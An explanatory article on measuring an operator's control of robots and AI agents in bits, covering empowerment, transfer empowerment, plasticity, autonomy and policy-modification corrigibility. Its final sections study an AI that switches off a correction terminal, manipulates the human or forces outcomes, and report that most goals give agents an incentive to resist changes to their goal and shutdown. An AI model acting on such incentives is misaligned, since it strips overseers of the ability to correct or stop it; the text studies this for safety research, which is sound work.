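# Measuring in bits how far an operator controls an agent: empowerment and channel capacity

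## What does it mean to measure control of an agent in bits?

Information theory is the mathematical study of how much one thing reveals about another. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 as a theory of communication, in which a sender transmits a message to a receiver through a channel that may garble it. The same model can describe an operator directing an agent. The operator is any person or system outside the agent that tries to direct, correct or stop it, and the agent may be a robot or a language model. The operator sends an instruction, and the agent acts. The operator's control can then be measured by how much the agent's behaviour reveals about the instruction, in bits. One bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives.

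The best-known measure of control in bits is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) for agents acting on their surroundings. Later researchers applied it to people and the machines around them. For example, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study it as one way to track the power that humans keep as AI systems spread through society. Empowerment is attractive partly because it does not require specifying what anybody wants. It applies to any system whose probabilities can be written down.

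### A robot with two instructions

Suppose that an operator can tell a robot to turn left or to turn right, and that the robot then turns one way or the other. Call the instruction $U$ and the turn $A$. Before the operator speaks, a bystander is unsure which instruction will come, and entropy measures how unsure:

$$H(U) = -\sum_u p(u)\,\log_2 p(u).$$

If the operator picks each instruction half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. If the operator says "left" nine times in ten, the bystander can usually guess the instruction, and the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. If the operator always says "left", the entropy is 0. The entropy of a two-way choice is written $h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the two alternatives, so $h(0.5) = 1$ and $h(0.1) \approx 0.47$.

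Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

$$I(U;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid U).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the turn that remains, on average, for someone who has heard the instruction. Take a robot that obeys 90% of the time, whichever instruction it gets, and an operator who gives both instructions equally often. The robot then turns left half the time overall, so $H(A) = 1$. Someone who has heard the instruction still faces a one-in-ten chance of a wrong turn, so $H(A \mid U) = h(0.1) \approx 0.47$. The difference is about 0.53 bits. If the robot's turn matches the instruction only half the time, at random, hearing the instruction is no help in predicting the turn, and the mutual information is 0. (This is a different robot from one that obeys half the time and tosses a coin otherwise. The coin comes up right on half of the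 remaining occasions, so that robot matches the instruction 75% of the time and carries 0.19 bits.)

There is an awkwardness in using mutual information as a measure of control, because it depends on the operator's habits as well as on the robot. Keep the 90% robot and let the operator say "left" nine times in ten. The robot now turns left 82% of the time, $H(A)$ drops to 0.68, and the mutual information drops to 0.21 bits. Nothing about the robot has changed. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the largest value that any choice of input probabilities can give:

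$$C = \max_{p(u)} I(U;A).$$

If a robot errs equally often on both instructions, the capacity is reached by sending each instruction half the time, and it equals 1 minus the entropy $h$ of the error. For a robot that obeys 90% of the time, that is $1 - h(0.1) \approx 0.53$ bits.

| Share of instructions obeyed | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
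| 100% | 1 |

Capacity does not rise in proportion to the percentage of instructions a robot obeys. A robot that obeys 60% of the time has a capacity close to zero, and going from 90% to 99% adds more capacity than going from 50% to 75%. The 90% robot's capacity of 0.53 bits means that, over very many turns, an operator who is free to repeat and cross-check instructions can reliably communicate slightly more than one two-way choice for every two turns the robot makes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues interpret their own, more elaborate capacity in the same way, as a limit over repeated uses. On any single turn, the 90% robot still has a one-in-ten chance of going the wrong way, which could be dangerous at the top of a staircase. Capacity also depends only on how well the turn identifies the instruction, so a robot that always does the reverse of what it is told has a capacity of one full bit, the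 same as a robot that always obeys.

### Why the state has to be held fixed

So far the robot has responded in the same way in every situation. Now suppose that "left" means the robot's own left, that the robot may be facing north or south, and that someone logs each instruction and the compass direction in which the robot then drives. "Left" sends it west when it faces north and east when it faces south. If it is equally likely to face either way, half of the "left" instructions send it west and half send it east, and the same goes for "right". The mutual information between instruction and direction is then 0, even though the robot obeys every instruction perfectly.

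The pattern is the logical operation XOR, or "exclusive or". Write 0 for left, north and west, and 1 for right, south and east. The direction is then 1 exactly when one of the instruction and the facing is 1 and the other is 0. With both inputs fair coin flips, neither alone gives any clue to the output, while the two together fix it completely. The remedy is conditional mutual information, which computes the mutual information separately within each state $S$ and averages the results:

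$$I(U;A \mid S) = \sum_s p(s)\, I(U;A \mid S=s).$$

Once we know whether the robot faced north or south, the instruction determines the direction, which is worth 1 bit in either case. The average is therefore 1 bit, compared with 0 when we ignored which way the robot faced.

Which of the two numbers is right depends on what the operator knows. An operator who cannot see the robot cannot choose between east and west, so 0 is a fair description of that operator's control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, that the capacity available to an actor with no knowledge of the state is never larger than the average capacity with partial knowledge, which is never larger than the average with full knowledge. All three cases occur at the junction. An operator who judges the robot's facing correctly nine times in ten gets 0.53 bits over its compass direction,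 exactly what a perfectly informed operator gets from a robot that disobeys one time in ten, so the figure alone does not distinguish the operator's ignorance from the robot's disobedience.

Leaving the state out can also inflate the measurement. For example, a robot's own program might stop it at red lights and drive it on at green, while an operator calls "stop" at red and "go" at green. If the two colours are equally common, the log shows a full bit of mutual information between instructions and behaviour, even if the robot has no microphone. Holding the light fixed reduces this to 0, as it should, but the operator never said "go" at red, so we can't tell from the log whether the robot is unable to hear or would obey if tested. To tell which is true, someone has to try both instructions under the same light. Salge and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of the channel,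 whose probabilities must describe what happens when someone intervenes to set the input, excluding any correlation due to a common cause or to the output influencing the input.

### When operator and agent react to each other

Backwards influence is the normal case in practice. Operators watch what an agent does and adjust what they say next, so the behaviour shapes the instructions as well as the other way round. Picture a robot that turns left or right at random, and an operator who calls out, at each step, the turn that the robot made a step earlier. After ten steps the two records have 9 bits of mutual information, and the operator has had no influence whatever. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, use a pair of sequences with this structure to show what separates mutual information from directed information, which counts influence in one direction only. For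 instructions $U$ and actions $A$ over $n$ steps it is

$$I(U^n \to A^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(U^i; A_i \mid A^{i-1}),$$

where $U^i$ stands for all the instructions up to and including step $i$, and $A^{i-1}$ for all the actions before it. In words: take someone who already knows everything the robot has done, work out how much the instructions so far would improve that person's prediction of the robot's next action, and add up the improvements over all steps. With the echoing operator every term is 0, because the instructions only repeat what the action record already contains. In the opposite direction, from past actions to the next instruction, the sum is 9 bits. The two directions always add up to the mutual information, provided that one counts the backward flow with a delay of one step. Directed information can therefore never exceed mutual information, and the two are equal only when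 nothing flows back.

James Massey gave the definition its present form in 1990, for communication channels whose sender can see what arrives at the other end. The online notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) traces the idea back to a 1973 paper by Hans Marko, whose measure Massey said he had modified slightly. Marko was interested in dialogue, and Tsur and colleagues recount that one of his cases was the interaction of two monkeys. He described one pattern as that of a "dictator", an animal that sent more information to its partner than it received and whose behaviour was the less predictable of the two.

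Directed information does not solve the traffic light problem. If the operator calls "stop" a moment before the robot brakes, the instruction predicts the action, so the directed information is positive even if the robot has no microphone. For this reason, the notebook on directed information expresses wariness about treating the measure as a formal account of causation, though it adds that Maxim Raginsky's work connecting the measure with graphical models of cause and effect has shaken that view. Measuring an operator's control still requires instructions that vary independently of whatever else the agent is responding to.

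### Empowerment: the influence an actor could have

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were looking for a general-purpose drive for artificial animals. Designers usually have to write a new goal function for each creature and task, and the three wanted one that would work for any body in any environment. Their proposal was that an agent with nothing particular to do should prefer situations in which it *could* do many different things. To put a number on this they treated the agent's own body and surroundings as a channel. The agent carries out a sequence of $n$ actions, $A_1$ to $A_n$, and then reads its sensor. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the actions to that reading, $O_n$:

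$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O_n).$$

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes that the agent's sensor can tell apart. Knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when every reachable outcome is equally likely. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an infinite square grid that senses its own position and can step in four directions or stay put. After one step it can be in any of 5 cells, which gives $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. After two steps it can be in any of 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits. There are 25 two-step sequences, but many end in the same cell, and sequences with the same result count once. An agent with a hundred actions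 that all lead to the same sensor reading therefore has an empowerment of 0. When results are noisy, counting outcomes is not enough, and an algorithm is needed to find the maximum mutual information.

The grid also shows how much the measure depends on the choice of outcome. In five steps the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocks some paths, so the figure near it drops slightly, to 5.86 at the lowest. If the agent can push the box and the sensor reports the box's position along with the agent's, the figure rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can reach about 220 combinations of the two positions. If the sensor leaves out the box's position, the figure returns to 5.93 everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box, because effects that the outcome variable does not register add nothing to the figure.

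The formula takes the maximum over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions, so the result does not depend on how the agent actually behaves. An agent that never moves and one that roams all day have the same empowerment if they stand on the same cell. Salge and colleagues point out that the action probabilities that attain the maximum generally differ from those by which an agent acts, even an agent built to seek empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising behaviour as a device for scoring a state and do not claim that anyone will behave that way. Capacity therefore measures possible influence, which is often what an operator wants to know, since a supervisor who has not had to correct a machine all year may still be able to. The maximum also assumes an actor who knows the channel and makes the best use of it, so a newcomer who has not yet found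 out which commands work has less influence in practice than the capacity of the link.

In Klyubin's formula, the agent chooses all $n$ actions in advance, without observing anything along the way. Philippe Capdepuy later dropped that restriction. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions. In Capdepuy's, the maximum is taken over ways of acting that may respond to each new observation, and directed information from actions to observations replaces mutual information. Suppose that, at the junction, the operator learns which way the robot is facing only after the first of two steps. If the operator must fix both instructions beforehand, they cannot choose between east and west, and Klyubin's formula gives 0 bits. If they may look before giving the second instruction, they can choose, and Capdepuy's version, which counts the sight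 of the robot among the observations, gives 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a similar form, defined over the whole course of events, and note that it is never smaller than the original. It is at most the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of available actions, so ten two-way instructions can carry at most 10 bits.

### The operator as the actor

In the original definition, the agent acts and the same agent senses the result. To measure an operator's control the roles have to shift: the operator becomes the actor, and the agent's behaviour becomes part of what the operator's actions bring about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues carry this out for a human $h$ and a robot $r$ in a shared environment. The robot has a policy $\pi_r$, a rule that gives the probability of each robot action $a_r$ in each state. Averaging over the robot's actions yields the channel that the human faces:

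$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r).$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $a_h$ the human's action and $s'$ the next state. The robot does not appear on the left-hand side, but its policy sets the probabilities. Two people in identical rooms with identical controls can therefore have quite different empowerment if their robots follow different policies, and a software update to the robot can change a person's empowerment. In the two-instruction case, the robot is the entire channel, and the noise comes from the robot disobeying instructions.

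Abel and colleagues reach the same relation from the agent's side. They define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from what it observes to what it does, and prove that this equals the empowerment of its environment. In their example, Alice and Bob each observe only the other's actions, so Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment. If Bob is an operator and Alice a machine, his power to influence her equals her openness to influence. This equality depends on Alice observing nothing but Bob. A working agent also takes in camera images, documents and messages from strangers, and its plasticity covers all of them, so it may be highly plastic while its operator accounts for almost none of that influence.

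Measuring control in bits also requires choosing what counts as the channel's output. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ask whether turning a page with the left hand is a different act from turning it with the right. The acts differ only if the feel of the hands counts as well as the visible page. The paper resolves this by counting whatever the agent's own sensors register. When the actor is an operator, the definition no longer settles what to count. The output could be the agent's next action, the state of the world some time later, or the policy the agent will follow from then on, and an operator can have many bits of control over one of these and none over another.

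## Which channel runs from the operator to the agent?

Several channels can run from the operator to the agent. For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a remote control with a left button and a right button. If the robot always turns as the buttons direct, the channel from instruction to turn carries 1 bit. The owner can also pick the robot up and put it down in any of four rooms. If its sensors can tell the rooms apart, the channel from the owner's actions to the robot's sensors carries at least 2 bits, even when the remote's batteries are dead. Pressing the buttons and moving the robot don't change its program, so the owner has 0 bits of influence over its policy.

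Researchers have built measures on at least five pairs of input and output:

| Input | Output | Measure | What a high figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instruction | Agent's next action | Capacity of the instruction channel | The action can identify the instruction |
| Operator's actions | Agent's later sensor readings | Transfer empowerment | The operator can put the agent in many distinguishable situations |
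| Everything the agent observes | Agent's actions | Plasticity | Observations, whatever their origin, influence the agent |
| Human's policy now | AI's policy later | Policy-modification corrigibility | The human can bring about many different policies in the AI |
| Human's goal | Later events | Goal revelation | Events disclose which goal the human was pursuing |

### Transfer empowerment in place of obedience

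In a 1942 short story, Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that laws put into words are of little use to a robot, because it would need an unambiguous understanding of "harm" and of every possible order. Humans lack that understanding too, as court cases about harm show.

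Their proposal is to replace each law with a channel capacity that the robot tries to keep high. The law against harm becomes the human's own empowerment, which runs from the human's actions to the human's sensors. The law of self-preservation becomes the robot's empowerment. The law of obedience becomes human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors:

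$$\mathfrak{E}^{h\to r}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^h_1,\dots,a^h_n)} I(A^h_1,\dots,A^h_n;\, O^r_n \mid S=s).$$

Here $A^h_1$ to $A^h_n$ are the human's next $n$ actions, $O^r_n$ is the robot's sensor reading after the last of them, and $s$ is the starting state. This is Klyubin's formula, except that the sensor belongs to the robot and not to the human who acts.

A person can change the robot's sensor reading by two routes. The first is through the world alone. For example, someone who blocks a doorway changes where the robot ends up, even if the robot ignores people. The second is through the robot, which perceives what the person does and responds. Only the second route resembles obedience, but the formula gives one figure for both combined.

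Salge and Polani illustrate each route with a simulation. A human and a robot move about a flat area with obstacles, and the robot's sensor registers only its own position. A safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever the human is within a fixed distance. Salge and Polani computed and mapped the transfer empowerment for every position the robot could occupy. When the safety mechanism was the human's only influence, the map showed a faint bright ring around the human at the shutdown distance, where the human could stop or release the robot by taking a step. In the other simulation, the robot also copied the human's movements whenever it had a clear line of sight. Transfer empowerment was then much higher, and the best positions were some way off, in view of the human but safely outside the shutdown zone. Salge and Polani call this kind of closeness "operational proximity", which depends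 on whether the human can affect the robot rather than on the distance between them.

The maps are fairly narrow proofs of principle. They show that a robot seeking high transfer empowerment would go to the ring in one case and into view in the other. The copying was part of the set-up, so the maps don't show a robot learning to respond to people. Salge and Polani expect that a robot free to adjust its own responses would make them more reliable, since this would raise the transfer empowerment. They also describe a physical robot that used a map of its own empowerment to avoid tight passages while following a person around a room, but its programmers had hard-coded it to follow the person.

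Consistent responses raise the figure, even if the robot does not obey. As with the robot that always does the reverse of its instructions, it doesn't matter which response goes with which human action, as long as the responses are distinguishable and reliable. Salge and Polani regard this as a foundation for command, since a person could learn the regularities and use certain movements as "proto-gestures" to direct the robot. They acknowledge that this is far from giving a robot verbal orders. It also requires the human to learn how the robot behaves, whereas Asimov's law of obedience requires the robot to understand the human.

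Taking the robot's sensors as the output creates a further difficulty. A robot with a microphone and no wheels would have very high transfer empowerment, because everything a person says changes its sensor reading, but it could not carry out an order to move. The simulations avoid this by giving the robot only a position sensor. Salge and Polani say the choice of sensors matters, because if the human and the robot could both sense the whole world, transfer empowerment would equal the human's own empowerment. To measure command, the designer has to restrict the output to things the robot does.

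The quantities can also conflict. In the simulation with the safety mechanism, the robot's own empowerment began to drop in the same area where the human's transfer empowerment rose. Both concern the robot's position, and Salge and Polani observe that if one party has full control of a variable, the other has none. A robot that maximised a mixture of the quantities would therefore need to weight them. Giving the human's empowerment strict priority would not work, because the robot could nearly always increase it slightly, so the other two would never affect its choices. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot with a long enough planning horizon would need only the human's empowerment, because a working, responsive robot adds to a person's future options, but they did not test this in their simulations.

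Adding to a person's options is different from doing what the person says, though, as another of their simulations shows. A laser beam blocks the human's way but does not harm the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and opens the passage. A robot that went there would be helpful, but the human need not have any means of directing it. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. Their "altruistic" agents choose actions that maximise another agent's empowerment. The researchers stress that this does not maximise the altruist's influence over that agent, a goal they leave for future work.

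### Coupled empowerment in game companions

Transfer empowerment had an earlier trial in a computer game, where it ran the other way. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, wanted a companion for the player that would behave sensibly in a game its programmers had never seen. (An NPC is a non-player character, one that the computer controls.) At each turn their companion picked the action with the highest expected value of

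$$0.5\,\mathfrak{E}^{P} + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}^{C} + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}^{C\to P},$$

where $\mathfrak{E}^{P}$ is the player's empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}^{C}$ the companion's, and $\mathfrak{E}^{C\to P}$ the transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. All three looked two actions ahead. The weights came from trial and error.

The test game was a simple dungeon in which the characters move, shoot or wait. With any positive weight on the player's empowerment, the companion killed an enemy that was about to shoot the player. A second test showed the purpose of the transfer term. The player walked through a narrow corridor into another room. A corridor offers few moves, so a companion that maximized only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of the first room. With a weight of at least 0.3 on transfer empowerment, the companion followed the player. In a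 third test, enemies threatened both characters at once. The companion first got itself out of danger and let the player take a wound, then killed the player's attacker. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself instead.

Guckelsberger and colleagues had to fix two problems. In many games a wounded character acts as well as a healthy one until it dies, so a companion that looks two moves ahead sees no harm in a wound. They made the outcomes of a character's actions less reliable as its health fell, so its empowerment fell too. The companion also tended to keep out of the player's line of fire, because its model treated every action by the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion. They added a "trust" rule that deleted from the model any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. The companion then plans as though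 the player would never destroy it. That assumption suits a game but would be false for an operator with an off switch.

The evidence consists of the researchers' own descriptions of what happened in scenarios they designed, and they left whether people enjoy playing with such a companion to later work. For the question of control, the direction of the transfer term is the bigger limitation, because it rewarded the companion for being able to affect the player, including by blocking or shooting them. Salge and Polani give two reasons for preferring the human-to-robot direction in a servant. A robot can adjust how it responds to a person, whereas people should not have to adjust how they respond to the robot. A robot that seeks influence over a person also has an incentive to take control away from that person. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, 2018) uses the player's empowerment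 for the opposite purpose, describing adversaries that choose actions to raise their own empowerment and lower the player's.

### Plasticity: everything the agent observes

Plasticity, defined by Abel and colleagues, measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Because the agent's actions are the channel's output, plasticity is 0 for a robot that hears everything but does nothing, whereas transfer empowerment can miss this failure to respond. Plasticity is also 0 for an agent that follows a fixed script or whose actions depend only on how many steps have passed.

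Ordinary directed information compares two records of equal length that both start at the beginning. That is too rigid for asking how Monday's instructions affect what a robot does on Friday. Abel and colleagues therefore define a generalised directed information, in which one can choose a window of observations, from step $a$ to step $b$, and a separate window of actions, from $c$ to $d$:

$$I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d}) = \sum_{i=k}^{d} I\big(O_a,\dots,O_m;\, A_i \mid A^{i-1},\, O^{a-1}\big).$$

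Here $k$ is the later of steps $a$ and $c$, and $m$ is the earlier of steps $b$ and $i$, so an observation never counts towards an action that preceded it. $A^{i-1}$ and $O^{a-1}$ stand for all the actions and observations up to those steps. For each action in the chosen window, the formula measures how much the observations in the observation window improve a prediction of that action, given all earlier actions and everything observed before the observation window opened. Conditioning on the earlier observations removes common causes. If an order on Sunday determined both Monday's instruction and Friday's action, Monday's instruction adds nothing to the figure. Conditioning on the earlier actions removes influence that has already shown up in behaviour. If the robot's behaviour on Tuesday revealed what Monday's instruction was, that instruction adds nothing to the figure for Friday, even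 if the robot is still following it. A robot that faithfully follows one order for a long time may therefore score very little.

Plasticity is the largest value of this quantity over the set of environments being considered. With a single environment there is nothing to maximise, so plasticity measures the influence that actually occurs. Oddly, every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, as Abel and colleagues point out. For example, if an operator always alternates "left" and "right", a robot may obey every instruction and still have zero plasticity, because the instructions are predictable and knowing them doesn't improve predictions of its turns. Abel and colleagues explain that an environment that could not have been otherwise gives the agent nothing to react to. The robot's obedience shows up only if the set of environments includes an operator whose instructions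 vary unpredictably.

The equality between an agent's plasticity and its environment's empowerment follows almost directly from how Abel and colleagues define the two parties. An agent is anything that maps a history to a probability distribution over next actions, and an environment is anything that does the same for next observations. Swapping the names therefore turns every agent into an environment, and the formula for one party's plasticity is identical to the formula for the other's empowerment. In practice, this means that an agent open to influence still has no plasticity unless someone has something to communicate to it. Abel and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob playing poker. The more chips Alice has, the more different bets she can make, and the more plastic Bob can be.

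### Can an agent be open to influence and influential at once?

Abel and colleagues also prove that plasticity and empowerment limit each other. For a stretch of an agent's actions and a stretch of its observations, the empowerment from the actions to the observations plus the plasticity from the observations to the actions can't exceed the information that either stretch could hold, whichever is smaller. The proof extends to such stretches the rule that the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the mutual information, which is never greater than the entropy of either side.

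For example, an operator and a robot might interact for ten rounds. In each round, the operator says "left" or "right", and then the robot turns left or right. The record of the operator's commands and the record of the robot's turns can therefore each hold at most 10 bits.

| What happens | Robot's plasticity | Robot's empowerment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator tosses a coin for each instruction, robot obeys | 10 | 0 | 10 |
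| Robot turns at random, operator repeats its previous turn | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Five rounds of obedience, then five of repetition | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Both toss coins and ignore each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the operator fully determines the robot's turns, so the operator can't learn anything new from them. The theorem describes this tension between control and learning. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, a coin toss sets the light and the lever does nothing. In the room at the other end, the mouse controls the light completely, and the rooms in between mix the two.

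An operator can still gain control without reducing the agent's influence. The theorem sets a ceiling on the sum of plasticity and empowerment, and the robot in the bottom row of the table is far below it. If that robot starts to obey 90% of the time, its plasticity rises from 0 to 5.3 bits and its empowerment stays the same. One has to fall for the other to rise only when the sum is near the ceiling. The limit also applies only when both flows connect the same two stretches, as Abel and colleagues note, so an agent may alternate between being open to influence and exerting it. For example, a robot can take instructions in the morning and rearrange a warehouse in the afternoon.

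The theorem concerns flows that run in opposite directions between two parties. Salge and Polani's similar-sounding remark that control of a variable is a limited resource concerns a different conflict, in which a human and a robot compete to determine the same variable, the robot's position.

### One operator among many influences

Plasticity measures the influence of everything the agent observes, so it can be high even when the operator has little influence. For example, a warehouse robot might make two choices on each trip. It enters one of eight aisles according to the label on the parcel, and at the end of the aisle it either stops or drives on, following the operator's instruction 60% of the time. If all labels and both instructions are equally common and vary independently, the labels contribute 3 bits per trip and the operator contributes 0.03. The robot's plasticity is 3.03 bits,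 and anyone who can print labels has about a hundred times the operator's influence. With sixteen aisles, the plasticity would rise to 4.03 bits, but the operator would still contribute 0.03.

The formula can be made to separate the operator from the rest. Write $U_i$ for the operator's instruction at step $i$ and $W_i$ for everything else that the agent observes. The directed information from observations to actions then splits into two sums:

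$$I(O^n \to A^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(W^i; A_i \mid A^{i-1}) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(U^i; A_i \mid A^{i-1}, W^i).$$

The sum on the right containing $U^i$ measures how much the instructions add for someone who already knows everything else the agent has observed. In the warehouse this gives the operator's 0.03 bits, as it should. When the influences interact, the split can depend on which one is put first. Suppose a robot turns as instructed if a stranger's sign is green and does the reverse if it is red, which is the XOR pattern again. The formula above credits the full bit to the operator, but putting the instructions first and the sign second would credit it to the stranger. The bit belongs to the two of them jointly, and whether the operator can use it depends on whether the operator can see the sign.

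Shah and colleagues handle several parties differently, modelling each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as noise on that channel, so one party's activity reduces another's capacity. When they mechanically joined two simulated agents and let each maximise its own empowerment, one dominated if their strengths were unequal, and they cooperated if their strengths were similar. An operator whose instructions compete with other people's faces the same kind of interference, although Shah and colleagues did not calculate one agent's capacity to influence another.

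### Autonomy: what the surroundings do not determine

One might hope to get at control from the opposite side, by measuring how much of an agent's behaviour comes from within. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues made a tentative proposal of this kind in a working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, which later appeared in a journal as *Autonomy* (2008). They start from the mutual information between one state of a system and the next, conditional on the history of its environment:

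$$I(X_{t+1};\, X_t \mid \text{history of the environment}).$$

A robot that alternates between left and right on an internal clock, starting from a random side, has an autonomy of 1 bit. Its surroundings give no clue to its next turn, but its previous turn determines it. A robot that always follows a stream of random instructions has an autonomy of 0, because someone who knows the instructions learns nothing more about its next turn from the previous one. A robot that turns at random also has an autonomy of 0, since its previous turn doesn't help predict the next. Autonomy is above 0 only when something persists inside the system, and *Autonomy*, a research report for the Max Planck Society (Bertschinger, 2009), finds a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Low autonomy is therefore poor evidence that the operator controls the agent. The agent may be erratic, or its surroundings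 may determine its behaviour while the operator has little influence on them.

Ay and colleagues identify the attribution of control as a harder problem. Their formula, which includes the environment's history, works well when the system cannot influence its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring that history and using the plain mutual information between the system's successive states. The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to choose left or right, asks its operator to say that direction, and then turns as the operator says. The operator always complies. Given the instruction, the robot's request adds nothing to a prediction of its turn, so the formula that includes the environment's history yields an autonomy of 0. Without that history, the request predicts the turn perfectly, and the autonomy is 1 bit. Directed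 information from the operator to the robot is 0 if the record of the robot's actions includes the request, because the instruction only repeats it. If the record contains only the instructions and the turns, the same measure gives 1 bit of operator control.

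## How can one measure the power to change an agent's policy?

The vacuum cleaner's owner can steer it with a remote control and carry it from room to room, but cannot change its program. If a fault in the program makes the robot drive off the top of a staircase, for example, steering prevents a fall only while somebody is using the remote. A lasting repair has to change the robot's policy. Researchers in AI safety call an agent corrigible if it lets its operator correct it, change it or stop it.

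Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, expressed one part of this disposition in bits in a blog post, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). He adapted empowerment, replacing the actor's actions with the human's current policy and the sensor reading with the AI's later policy.

### A game in which events can rewrite a policy

Turner models the human and the AI as two players in a game, without assuming that either is trying to win anything. The game has a set of states, a set of actions and two rules that neither player controls. The first rule, $T$, gives the probabilities of the next state from the present state and both players' actions. The second, $f$, determines what policy each player will have next. For the AI it reads

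$$\pi^{AI}_{t+1} = f(\pi^{AI}_t,\, s_t,\, a^H,\, a^{AI}),$$

where $\pi^{AI}_t$ is the AI's policy at time $t$, $s_t$ is the state, and $a^H$ and $a^{AI}$ are the two players' actions. In each round, both players act according to their current policies, $T$ produces the next state, and $f$ updates both policies.

In Turner's game, $f$ can change a player's policy based on what happens in the world. For example, if the human types a new program into a terminal, $f$ can replace the AI's policy with that program. $f$ can update the human's policy in the same way, so the AI may be able to change the human's policy too. Standard models of decision-making have nothing like $f$, because in them a player chooses a policy independently of the state of the world.

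The policy-modification corrigibility of an AI, from state $s_t$ and by a later time $n$, is

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{human}})} I\big(\pi^H_t;\, \pi^{AI}_n \,\big|\, s_t,\, \pi^{AI}_t\big).$$

Here $\Pi^{\text{human}}$ is the set of policies that are "cognitively accessible" to the human, meaning roughly those a person could think of and carry out. The formula is the capacity of the channel from the human's policy at time $t$ to the AI's policy at time $n$, given the state and the AI's current policy.

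Measuring influence over policies instead of actions changes which agents score well. Turner gives the example of an AI that mirrors the human's movements, jumping left when the human jumps left. If there are two directions to jump in, the channel from the human's movements to the AI's carries one bit. But "copy the human" is a single policy, and the AI follows it whatever the human does, so its score for policies is 0.

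The score also counts only changes that depend on the human. In the example that motivated the measure, an AI can move among three places, A, B and C. Unless it disables the correction mechanism on its first move, it receives a new policy that takes it to A. Turner considers the AI corrigible if it leaves the mechanism alone. Strictly, though, a correction that arrives whatever the human does gives a score of 0 bits. If the human can choose between sending the AI to A and leaving its policy unchanged, the score is 1 bit. If the human can also send it to B, the score is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, which fits Turner's requirement that an AI open to more corrections should score higher.

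An agent can have many possible policies, so the score can be high. A robot with two possible actions in each of ten situations has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies, and a human who could install any of them would score 10 bits. If the human can change only one entry per turn, there are 11 possible results after one turn (ten changes, or none), which gives 3.46 bits. After two turns there are at most 56, which gives 5.81 bits. Turner points out that when the human can change the policy only slowly, the score is low at first but can rise as $n$ increases. He also points out that the score depends on the human's abilities. Someone who can think of only four things to do scores at most 2 bits, however many policies the robot would accept.

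### The red and blue room

Turner's worked example is a room with blue walls. The human can attempt to colour the room red or blue, can "determine" its colour (a firmer version of the same act), or can type a new policy for the AI into a correction terminal. The AI can do nothing, switch the terminal off or on, persuade the human to choose a colour, manipulate the human towards a colour with some chance of success, or force a colour. Only the AI's action has an effect on the first turn, so the AI can switch off the terminal before the human can use it.

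Turner describes the results in words, but they are easy to turn into figures. Suppose that the terminal accepts $k$ policies, including the current one, and that any of them can be installed without interference. Each choice by the human then leads to a different policy, and the score is $\log_2 k$. With four policies:

| What the AI does | Score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Leaves the terminal on and does nothing | 2 |
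| Leaves the terminal on and tries to persuade the human | 2 |
| Switches the terminal off on the first turn, for good | 0 |
| Forces a colour on every turn | 0 |
| Switches the terminal off on the second turn, for good | 2 |

In the bottom row, switching off the terminal takes effect one step later, so a human who types in a new policy on the second turn still gets it installed. The score doesn't reflect that a human who waits longer loses the opportunity.

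According to Turner, almost every reward function that depends only on the state makes it optimal for the AI to force one colour or the other, which results in a minimal score. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives the general reason: an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it, so agents with almost any goal have an incentive to prevent changes to it. The paper treats shutdown as a special case in which the new goal is to shut down immediately.

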